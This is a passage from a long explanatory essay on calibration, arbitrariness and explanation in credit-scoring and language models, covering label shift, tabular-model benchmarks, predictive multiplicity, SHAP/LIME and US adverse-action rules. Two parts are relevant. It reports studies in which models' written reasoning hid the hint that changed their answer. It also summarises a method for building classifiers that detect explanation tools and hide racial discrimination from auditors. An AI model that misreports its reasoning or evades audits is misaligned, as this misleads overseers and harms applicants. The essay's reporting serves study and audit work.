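which grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on such gaps. As they grow, the probability of the leading class tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. The logistic model above is the special case with one region.

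A confidence threshold of the kind Chow proposed would not catch these inputs, because the model's confidence on them is well above it. But the failure depends on the model's design. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. For inputs far from every stored example, the scores approach zero and the probabilities approach an even split between the classes. This is more useful in an image classifier than in a credit model, because a lender whose usual default rate is 5% would read "50%" as a very bad risk rather than as a sign that the applicant is unlike the training data.

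The theorem applies only when inputs have no upper limit. Pixel values have a limit, and a lender can impose one by capping the ratio before scoring. With a cap of 1.0, the logistic model can still return a probability of up to 88%. For images, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on random noise, which also lowered its confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, in effect "none of the above", to the fixed set of outputs, and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

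### The same score when more people default

A score can also go wrong for an applicant who is in no way unusual. All it takes is a change in the population around them. The simplest case is label shift, where, as Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out, $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed and only the base rate changes. If $\pi$ is the base rate of default, Bayes' rule gives the odds of default for an applicant with inputs $x$ as

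$$\frac{P(\text{default} \mid x)}{P(\text{repay} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{default})}{p(x \mid \text{repay})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} .$$

Under label shift the first factor on the right stays the same, and only the second changes. So when the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correcting constant is the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

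If a model calibrated when 5% of borrowers defaulted gives a score of 20%, the odds are $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$. If 10% now default, the correction multiplies the odds by $(0.10/0.90)/(0.05/0.95) \approx 2.11$, which gives new odds of about 0.53 and a probability of $0.53/1.53 \approx 35\%$. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a new tabular model, contains the same rule for any number of classes, which reweights each class's probability and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

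The correction applies to groups of applicants as well as to individuals. If defaulters look as they did before, their scores are also distributed as before. So among applicants scored 20%, one in five defaults in the first population and about one in three in the second. A fixed scoring function gives both groups 20%, which can't be right for both. The same holds for every score strictly between 0 and 1. A fixed function could be right for both populations only if it scored every applicant 0 or 1 and was never wrong, and no lender has such a model. Any other model needs an extra input that indicates which population an applicant comes from.

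The problem is worse under concept shift, where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs stay the same. Because a model computes its confidence from the inputs alone, its scores don't change, however many of its predictions are now wrong. Average confidence can fall only if the model's inputs change, so whether confidence tracks accuracy depends a great deal on the kind of shift.

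### Calibration as a network improves, and as its data drift

The modern experiments start with familiar data, on which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks' calibration got worse as they made fewer classification errors. It traced this to greater capacity and to changes in normalisation and regularisation, techniques that stabilise training and limit overfitting. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy, was often also the most effective.

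Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. Analysts choose the $T$ that makes the outcomes in a held-out part of the training data most likely, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes. With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$. At $T = 2$, a prediction of 90% (log-odds of 2.2) becomes 75% (log-odds of 1.1). The predicted labels don't change, so accuracy stays the same.

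The method removes overconfidence that is spread evenly over data like the held-out set, but it adds no information about any other data. In the case that Hein and colleagues analyse, the gap between scores grows without limit, and it would still do so if it were halved.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, then ran a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on data that increasingly differed from the training set. According to the 2021 paper, accuracy and calibration both worsened as the data shifted. Worse calibration matters for silent failure because it means that stated confidence matched accuracy less closely. A drop in accuracy would be tolerable if confidence fell by the same amount, since users would see the warning.

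### From images to tables

Credit and behavioural risk models mostly use tabular data, on which researchers did much less of this testing. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a benchmark to fill this gap, with tasks such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarises its results for 19 types of model on 15 yes/no tasks. Methods designed to handle shift did not consistently beat gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each of the methods designed for shift lost some performance on familiar data. Tests of 22 methods on a second benchmark, WhyShift, gave much the same result.

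Tabular foundation models have since taken the top places in many rankings. These are large networks that developers pretrain on millions of artificial tables. The user gives the model a table of past cases along with the new ones, and it returns predictions in one pass without further training. TabPFN is the best known, and others include TabICL and Mitra. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan default data, and TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the strongest average results. The study used cross-validation, in which the test loans come from the same pool as the training loans, so its ranking does not cover changed conditions.

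TabPFN approximates Bayesian prediction, which averages over many possible explanations of the data, so it should be less confident where data are sparse. However, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out that in each artificial table used for pretraining, the past cases and the new ones come from the same source. Pretraining therefore gives the model no chance to learn to be less confident when new cases come from a different source.

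TabPFN's extrapolation falls between that of the line and the tree in the loan example. *TabularMath* (2026) built tables from small programs, so every input had a correct answer. Beyond the training range, TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend but rarely produced the exact answer.

### Did confidence fall along with accuracy?

Helli and colleagues measured both on 18 small datasets, eight artificial and ten real. They trained each model on cases up to some date, then tested it on held-out cases from the same period and on later ones. The table shows results for a neural network that averages its weights during training and a version of TabPFN that the researchers pretrained on artificial tables whose rules drift over time. Both models received the date as an input.

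| Model | Data | Accuracy, same period | Accuracy, later | ECE, same period | ECE, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged neural network | Artificial | 92.3% | 63.6% | 0.054 | 0.313 |
| Averaged neural network | Real | 74.5% | 62.0% | 0.155 | 0.242 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Artificial | 95.9% | 75.4% | 0.038 | 0.126 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real | 81.4% | 73.6% | 0.103 | 0.062 |

The first row is a fairly pure case of silent failure. The network's accuracy fell by 29 points and its calibration error rose by 26 points, so its confidence can hardly have changed. In the last row, by contrast, calibration improved after the shift.

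Ordinary TabPFN, without the special pretraining, also held up on the real data. Its accuracy fell from about 81% to about 70% after the shift, but its ECE stayed around 0.1. This is the most encouraging result for narrow models, but ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. A model that was 10 points underconfident before the shift and 10 points overconfident after it would have an ECE of 0.1 both times. The held-out sets were also small, which makes ECE unreliable. Helli and colleagues do report that the models they compared against were often overconfident on later data.

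One of their artificial datasets has clusters of points that move steadily over time. The models received data from times 0 to 3 and had to classify points at times 4 to 6. Ordinary TabPFN mostly kept its initial decision boundary. The drift-resilient version moved its boundary with the clusters and became less certain the further ahead it had to predict. So a narrow model can learn to be less certain about the future, at least when the future resembles the drifts in its pretraining. When Nguyen and colleagues tried the same version on their own 14 datasets, it worsened the results on three, and every shift that had been harmful remained harmful.

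Nguyen and colleagues used those 14 datasets for a different check on confidence, with newer models (TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2). On seven of the datasets, the shift lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and on one of those, a classification of forest land, it lowered accuracy by 83.5 points. The other seven shifts had little effect on accuracy or improved it. The researchers compared several ways of raising an alarm from a batch of 128 cases without waiting for outcomes. One method uses only the model's highest class probability, and they set it to give false alarms on 5% of normal batches.

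On six of the seven harmful shifts, this simple alarm went off for at least 96% of batches. On the seventh, a heart disease dataset, it went off for 74%. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that these models "can fail silently", since their confidence did change. However, the alarm also went off for between 22% and 100% of batches on the harmless shifts, including every batch of an income dataset where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. A change in confidence showed that the data looked different, but was a poor guide to whether the answers were wrong. Confidence may also shift enough to notice in a batch of 128 and still be far too high. A loan officer or doctor who sees only one score can't use this alarm, because it requires a batch.

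### When the base rate moves

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) provides data to test the theory's precise prediction about changes in the base rate. The study compared TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with five older methods, mainly a logistic regression adapted to rare events. In two of its real datasets, the event rate changed greatly between the development patients and the test patients. The rate of death or dependency fell from 80% to 55% in a stroke trial, and the outcome rate rose from 4.9% to 19% in a sepsis dataset.

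Both changes made every model's predicted risks inaccurate, whether it learned from 200 patients or 3,000. Ebrahim measured the error as the constant that must be added to every log-odds to make the average risk right. The median was between −1.1 and −1.5 in the stroke trial, where the predicted risks were too high, and between +1.2 and +1.5 for sepsis, where they were too low. Putting the two pairs of rates into the base-rate correction and taking logarithms gives −1.19 and +1.52. The models were therefore off by about as much as a fixed scoring function must be when the base rate moves that far, and architecture made little difference. TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 were slightly further off than the logistic regression.

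Refitting only an intercept and a slope on 500 local patients cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 20–22 percentage points to about 2 in the stroke trial, and from 12–14 points to about 3 for sepsis. Refitting on 100 patients helped less. The larger refit requires 500 patients whose outcomes are known, and that data isn't available when conditions first change.

The main part of Ebrahim's study was a simulation without any shift, in which the true risk of every simulated patient was known. Even there, the models were not always well calibrated. When trained on 3,000 patients, the logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 came close to the true risks in average, intercept and slope in only 63% to 83% of samples with an event rate of 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% of samples with an event rate of 3%.

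TabICLv2 did much worse, apparently because of its default temperature of 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. At an event rate of 10%, 8% to 13% of samples passed with that setting and 62% to 71% passed after Ebrahim changed it to 1.0, though a user would see nothing wrong in either version.

### Where performance is predictable

Narrow models do better on other recent benchmarks, which measure ranking rather than calibration. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks: predicting repayment of home equity credit, lead in children's blood across levels of poverty, and voter turnout in the American South for models given data only from other regions. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than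 a randomly chosen negative one. AUC fell by a modest 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, as earlier work had found for older models.

So a buyer choosing between models can learn something from ordinary test results. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A lender could add 1.5 to every log-odds, ruin the calibration completely, and leave the AUC untouched. Pure label shift also leaves it untouched, for the reason given above: defaulters and repayers each keep their old spread of scores. The home equity task counts as label shift in the benchmark, and yet AUC fell there, so more than the base rate must have changed. (The TableShift paper itself admits to using the term loosely.)

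How much a model's performance drops depends on how the new data differ from the training data. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested TabPFN v2 and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, on nine datasets from TableShift and WhyShift. Both were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift, and XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites a comparison of models on data in chronological order and on the same data shuffled. The passage of time markedly hurt the performance of models that predict by retrieving similar past cases, and it hurt plain neural networks less.

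*Beyond IID* (2026) is the largest of these benchmarks, with 142 datasets. Foundation models were competitive at predicting later cases from earlier ones on tables of up to 100,000 rows. They did worse than tuned older models on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Several of the paper's authors work for the company behind TabPFN, which if anything makes this unfavourable result more believable. Adding a recalibration step improved the probabilities of every model except TabPFN-2.6 and one neural network.

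That exception fits with *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), which applied TabPFN to numerical summaries of images, text and audio. With no distribution shift, TabPFN had the best average rank for calibration. Temperature scaling lowered the other methods' ECE to about the level TabPFN reached without adjustment. Some narrow models' confidence figures therefore deserve a fair amount of trust on data similar to their training data.

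### Language models before and after post-training

Language models can also start out well calibrated and then lose that calibration, but the best-documented cause is further training rather than new data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even base models (those with pretraining only) of a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated when calibration was measured over the meanings of answers rather than their exact wording. It then compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further to imitate good answers were reasonably calibrated. The third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training that rewards the answers people prefer), was badly miscalibrated.

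According to the paper, this is because the first two kinds of training use a proper loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the third does not. Most credit models also train on a proper loss, so in that respect they resemble a base language model more than a chatbot.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that chat-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so they did not establish how much of the damage to calibration came from the format itself.

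Calibration measurements on current systems vary widely, even for a single model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy was 0.1 percentage points. Many models from a month earlier were overconfident on the same portraits, one by 29 points. Newer models aren't always better calibrated, however. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of all the models tested.

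*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several models built to judge whether a text contains a hallucination, a narrow task with a fixed set of answers. They were overconfident on average, though less so than two GPT-6 models on the same task. The choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%.

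## Experiments on arbitrary scores and unfaithful reasons

A lender could train ten equally accurate and equally well-calibrated models that still disagree about a particular applicant. The applicant's score would then depend on which model the lender happened to keep. This is close to the arbitrariness that Farquhar and colleagues require of a confabulation.

Patients who confabulate also give false reasons, as Henry did when he explained his four children by saying they were adopted. Something similar can happen with credit models. US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and if the model is complex, the lender needs a second calculation to find the reasons. That calculation can be wrong even when the score is right.

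### Asking a language model ten times

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times and let only the random seed change. They then group the answers, placing two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. In their tests, another language model (GPT-3.5) judges what implies what. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups,

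$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c) ,$$

where $P(c)$ is, in the simplest version, the share of the answers that fall in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If six name KRAS G12C as the target of Sotorasib and four name KRAS G12D, it is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. A randomly chosen right answer scored as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was only 69% for entropy computed from the exact wording, because that measure also rises when the same answer is phrased differently.

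Semantic entropy detects arbitrariness, which is a useful but imperfect sign of error. It flagged a correct answer about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service because some of the sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year. It also misses any error that a model repeats every time.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Asking again can show how arbitrary an output is only if the system is partly random. A credit model returns the same score every time for the same applicant, so researchers who want to know how arbitrary that score is have to retrain the model instead. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions.

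*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) starts with a toy example of 100 cases and two yes/no features. The 50 cases with exactly one of the features are positive, and the 50 with neither or both are negative. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, can't represent this pattern. Four linear classifiers tie for the best result, each getting 75 cases right. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on any case.

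They then studied eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates in the United States. For each, they found the most accurate linear classifier and searched for rivals with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. The search used integer programming, an optimisation method that can cover every linear classifier rather than a sample. They report two figures:

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival gives the opposite prediction. It ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets.
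- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would flip if an agency switched to a single rival.

On ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, named after a commercial risk tool, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. For violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among white people.

These figures show how much models could disagree, because the search was designed to find models that contradict the first one. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions in a more ordinary way, changing only the settings that penalise large weights. Ambiguity on COMPAS was 10%, which is still a lot of people but far below 44%, and discrepancy was 7%.

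Predicting recidivism also leaves models plenty of room to disagree. Two models can give opposite yes/no predictions about someone only if one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The best COMPAS model was wrong about a third of the time, which allows a discrepancy of up to 66%. If a fraud model were wrong in 1% of cases, a second model with an error rate within one percentage point of that could disagree with it in at most 3% of cases.

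Changing the training data is a more natural test than searching for contradictions, since a lender or court could easily have had slightly different records. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, resampled the training data 101 times, so that each new sample repeated some people and omitted others. They trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on each sample and compared the forests' predictions for the same test cases. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models predict "no" and $B_1$ predict "yes", the self-consistency of the prediction is

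$$\mathrm{SC} = 1 - \frac{2\,B_0 B_1}{B\,(B-1)} ,$$

which is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree. A value of 1 means that all of them agree, and a value near 0.5 means an even split.

On COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18 or closer. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the prediction was effectively a coin toss. On Old Adult, an income dataset, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. Narrow models are evidently much more arbitrary on some tasks than on others.

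Disagreement between the models was a good warning of error. Cooper and colleagues built an ensemble that takes a vote and abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75. On the income data, a single forest was wrong 17% of the time on average. The ensemble was wrong in 8% of the cases it answered and would have been wrong in close to 40% of those it declined. On 244,107 New York mortgage records, the forests missed about 10% of positive cases, while the ensemble missed between 2% and 3% of the positive cases it answered.

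However, the ensemble would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS cases, which few courts or lenders would accept. A second version averages groups of models and then checks whether the averages agree. It abstains less often, but its error rate on the income data was 14%, not much better than a single forest's.

### Ten credit models and one applicant

Suppose a lender has trained ten equally accurate models and approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 10%. For one applicant, the models return 6%, 7%, 8%, 8%, 9%, 9%, 12%, 14%, 19% and 28%. Six would approve the loan and four would refuse it, which gives a self-consistency of

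$$\mathrm{SC} = 1 - \frac{2 \times 6 \times 4}{10 \times 9} \approx 0.47 .$$

The value can fall slightly below 0.5 when there are few models. The entropy of the split is 0.67, the same as for the six-to-four split over Sotorasib.

The lender happened to deploy the model that returns 19%, so the loan officer sees "19%, refuse" and none of the other nine scores. Combining the models would not settle whether to approve the applicant either, because a majority vote would approve the loan, while the average score of 12% would lead to a refusal.

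A six-to-four split doesn't always mean that the models disagree about the risk. If six of them returned 9.9% and four returned 10.1%, self-consistency would again be 0.47. The refusal would still be a matter of luck, but any cut-off has this effect on people close to it, and it would be odd to call a score of 10.1% a confabulation. Conversely, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) has an example of two classifiers that make the same yes/no predictions, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by the score would offer this person very different rates depending on the classifier.

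If the loan officer submits the application ten more times, the deployed model returns 19% each time, and the entropy of those answers is zero. The random choices took place during training, and the finished model repeats their result. A language model normally makes new random choices for each answer, so a suspicious user can expose a confabulation by asking again. A refused applicant can't do anything similar, because only the lender can retrain the model, and the lender has little reason to do so after a refusal.

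The difference is smaller when a language model runs at a temperature of zero, because it then always picks the most likely token and gives mostly the same answer each time. But its operator can raise the temperature and sample different answers from the same model, whereas an ordinary credit model has no setting that shows what the other nine would have returned.

The 19% also isn't necessarily wrong just because it is arbitrary, and Farquhar and colleagues count an output as a confabulation only if it is both. To find out whether the 19% is wrong for applicants of this kind, the lender would have to lend to them.

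### Models that differ only in their random seed

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good test results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for underspecification in several kinds of system in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One was a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Every six hours, it uses a patient's health record to estimate their risk over the next 48 hours.

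The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, five random seeds for each of three network designs, on data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs covering 703,782 patients. On ordinary test data the versions were nearly equal, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a standard measure of how well they picked out the true cases. The researchers then altered the test records, first moving all entries to a different time of day, then also removing blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

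These changes mostly affect hospital routine rather than the patient's kidneys, so a model that had learned physiology should hardly react to them. But performance fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in their seed, the changes pushed the predicted risk across the decision threshold far more often in one than in the other, and mostly at different moments in the records. D'Amour and colleagues count moments rather than patients, so their result can't be compared directly with the COMPAS figures, which are shares of people.

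The experiment is a practical counterpart to the proof by Shakhovska and colleagues that models with identical test results can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that if some of the equally good models fail in new conditions, an ensemble that averages them all will not necessarily beat one carefully chosen model. For the kidney model, they removed the time of day from the inputs and retrained, which did not worsen its results on the ordinary test, but this fix required someone to suspect that the time of day was a problem.

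### How a lender finds the reasons for a refusal

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to obtain the reasons. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do this, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official comment on its Regulation B. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, but listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason can be as brief as "length of residence", with no indication of whether the residence was too short.

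For a credit scoring system, the comment describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The first method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose that a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 175, and that an applicant scores 125.

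| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 60 | 10 | 85 | 35 |
| Card balances | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 10 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects card balances and length of credit history, and the second selects payment history and card balances. Both lists are accurate and comply with the comment. They differ because the first method compares this applicant with people who barely passed, while the second compares them with the average applicant.

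Some lenders use the score only to decide the clear cases and pass the middle band to a loan officer. If the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. When a lender relies on a credit bureau's score, the CFPB does not accept the factors that lowered that score as the reasons for the lender's own decision.

### LIME and SHAP

Complex models such as boosted trees and neural networks have no points to compare, because they combine their inputs in ways that don't show each factor's effect separately. Lenders therefore use attribution methods, which assign each input a positive or negative contribution to the score. Two of the best known are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

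LIME builds a simple imitation of the model around one applicant. It creates many artificial applicants by altering the real one's details and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to those similar to the real applicant. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They depend on how the method creates the artificial applicants and on what counts as similar, so two analysts can get different reasons from the same model.

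SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $F$ be the set of inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others take values from a reference group. The attribution of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr] .$$

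In words, the analyst adds the applicant's values one at a time, records how much the average score changes when input $j$ is added, and averages that change over every possible order.

A hypothetical model predicts a 5% risk of default for everyone except people with both full credit cards and a new job, for whom it predicts 45%. An applicant has both. If nobody in the reference group has either, whichever input is added second accounts for the whole 40-point increase, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 20 points. If instead half of the reference group have new jobs and none have full cards, adding the full cards first raises the average prediction from 5% to 25%, and adding them second raises it from 5% to 45%. The cards therefore receive 30 points, the average of the two increases, and the job receives 10.

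Neither division is false. The risk would have been 5% without the full cards and also 5% without the new job, so nothing in the model determines which of the two was the main reason. On a scorecard, where factors don't interact, SHAP with all applicants as the reference group gives exactly the same shortfalls as the CFPB's second method.

### Explanations that disagree or hide the real driver

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Their data included COMPAS and a set of German credit records. The methods often picked different inputs as the most important for the same prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work and had no agreed way to resolve them.

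LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. LIME estimates how the score would respond to small changes in an input, while SHAP measures the input's contribution relative to a reference group. If an applicant has an average value for an input, that input can matter a great deal by LIME's measure and not at all by SHAP's. But an applicant who reads "the principal reason" on a notice is unlikely to know which measure the lender used.

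To show that an explanation is unfaithful, researchers need to know what drives the model's decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier for the COMPAS data that decided real cases by race alone. It also contained a detector for the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create, which often have unrealistic combinations of values. When the detector flagged a case as artificial, the classifier used a harmless input instead of race. The explanations therefore described behaviour that real people never encountered, and often did not rank race first. The method fooled LIME more effectively than SHAP.

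This is strong evidence that a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from an auditor who relies on these methods, but much weaker evidence about honest lenders, whose models contain no such detector. Honest lenders can check a notice by replacing the input it names with a typical value and recomputing the score to see whether it improves. In the example with full cards and a new job, the score would improve whichever reason the notice gave. If the score hardly moves, the named input made little difference on its own.

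### Reasons that language models give

NIST's definition of confabulation includes made-up reasoning that seems to justify an answer. Researchers have tested for this in a similar way, by adding a known influence on the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In most cases, the reasoning justified the answer some other way, even though the hint had evidently changed it.

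Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both and construct an argument for each answer. Such patterns appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two experiments measure different things, so the 0.04% does not contradict the 25%.

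Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by softness or colour, the model gave a plausible account of how people do such a task, and it produced that account separately from the calculation.

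SHAP and LIME also produce their explanations separately from the score, but they compute them from the model's outputs by a published procedure, so an auditor with access to the model can repeat the calculation. The possible reasons are also limited to the factors in the model. An unfaithful notice may cite the length of someone's credit history when card balances lowered the score, but it won't cite a bankruptcy that isn't in the file unless the input data are wrong. The invention of specifics, the fifth criterion for confabulation, is therefore mostly absent.

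### Scorecards and exact reasons

Lenders can avoid unfaithful reasons by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin argues for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A scorecard simply adds up points, so if the applicant in the table had received 25 more points for card balances, the total would have been exactly 25 higher. An explanation based on those points can go wrong only in its choice of comparison group. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least on the kind of structured data lenders use.

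I find no good reply to this as far as faithfulness goes, but arbitrariness survives it.

 

Marx and colleagues present two scorecards for COMPAS with the same error rates, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing. One predicts that a certain person will be rearrested, and the other predicts that the same person won't. Being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points on the first and 10.3 on the second. The points on each scorecard exactly explain its own prediction, but the error rates give no basis for choosing between the two explanations. They conclude that, with an ambiguity of 44%, an analyst could produce conflicting explanations for 44% of the predictions.

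An exact reason also doesn't have to make sense as a cause. The CFPB's comment gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was the actual reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

### The current US rules

The comment requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is in effect a legal standard of faithfulness, and it makes no exception for complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB made clear that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against picking the closest reason from a sample form when that wasn't the actual reason.

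The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

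The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, the new rule removes the test for policies that have discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons given on a notice.

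From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will have to show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also cover those two activities. Seeing the data would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's unpaid debt, but an applicant with an accurate file still would not learn which entry lowered the score, or that six of ten equally good models would have approved the loan.

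## Credit models in changing economies

Benchmarks for dataset shift use datasets that researchers chose because they differ. An economic shock changes the data for everyone at once. A researcher can fit a model to loans made before the shock, apply it unchanged to later loans, and compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. This shows how wrong the model became, but it can't isolate the cause, because house prices, unemployment, lending standards and government policy may all change within a couple of years, and those changes aren't randomly assigned.

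### Subprime mortgages, 1997–2006

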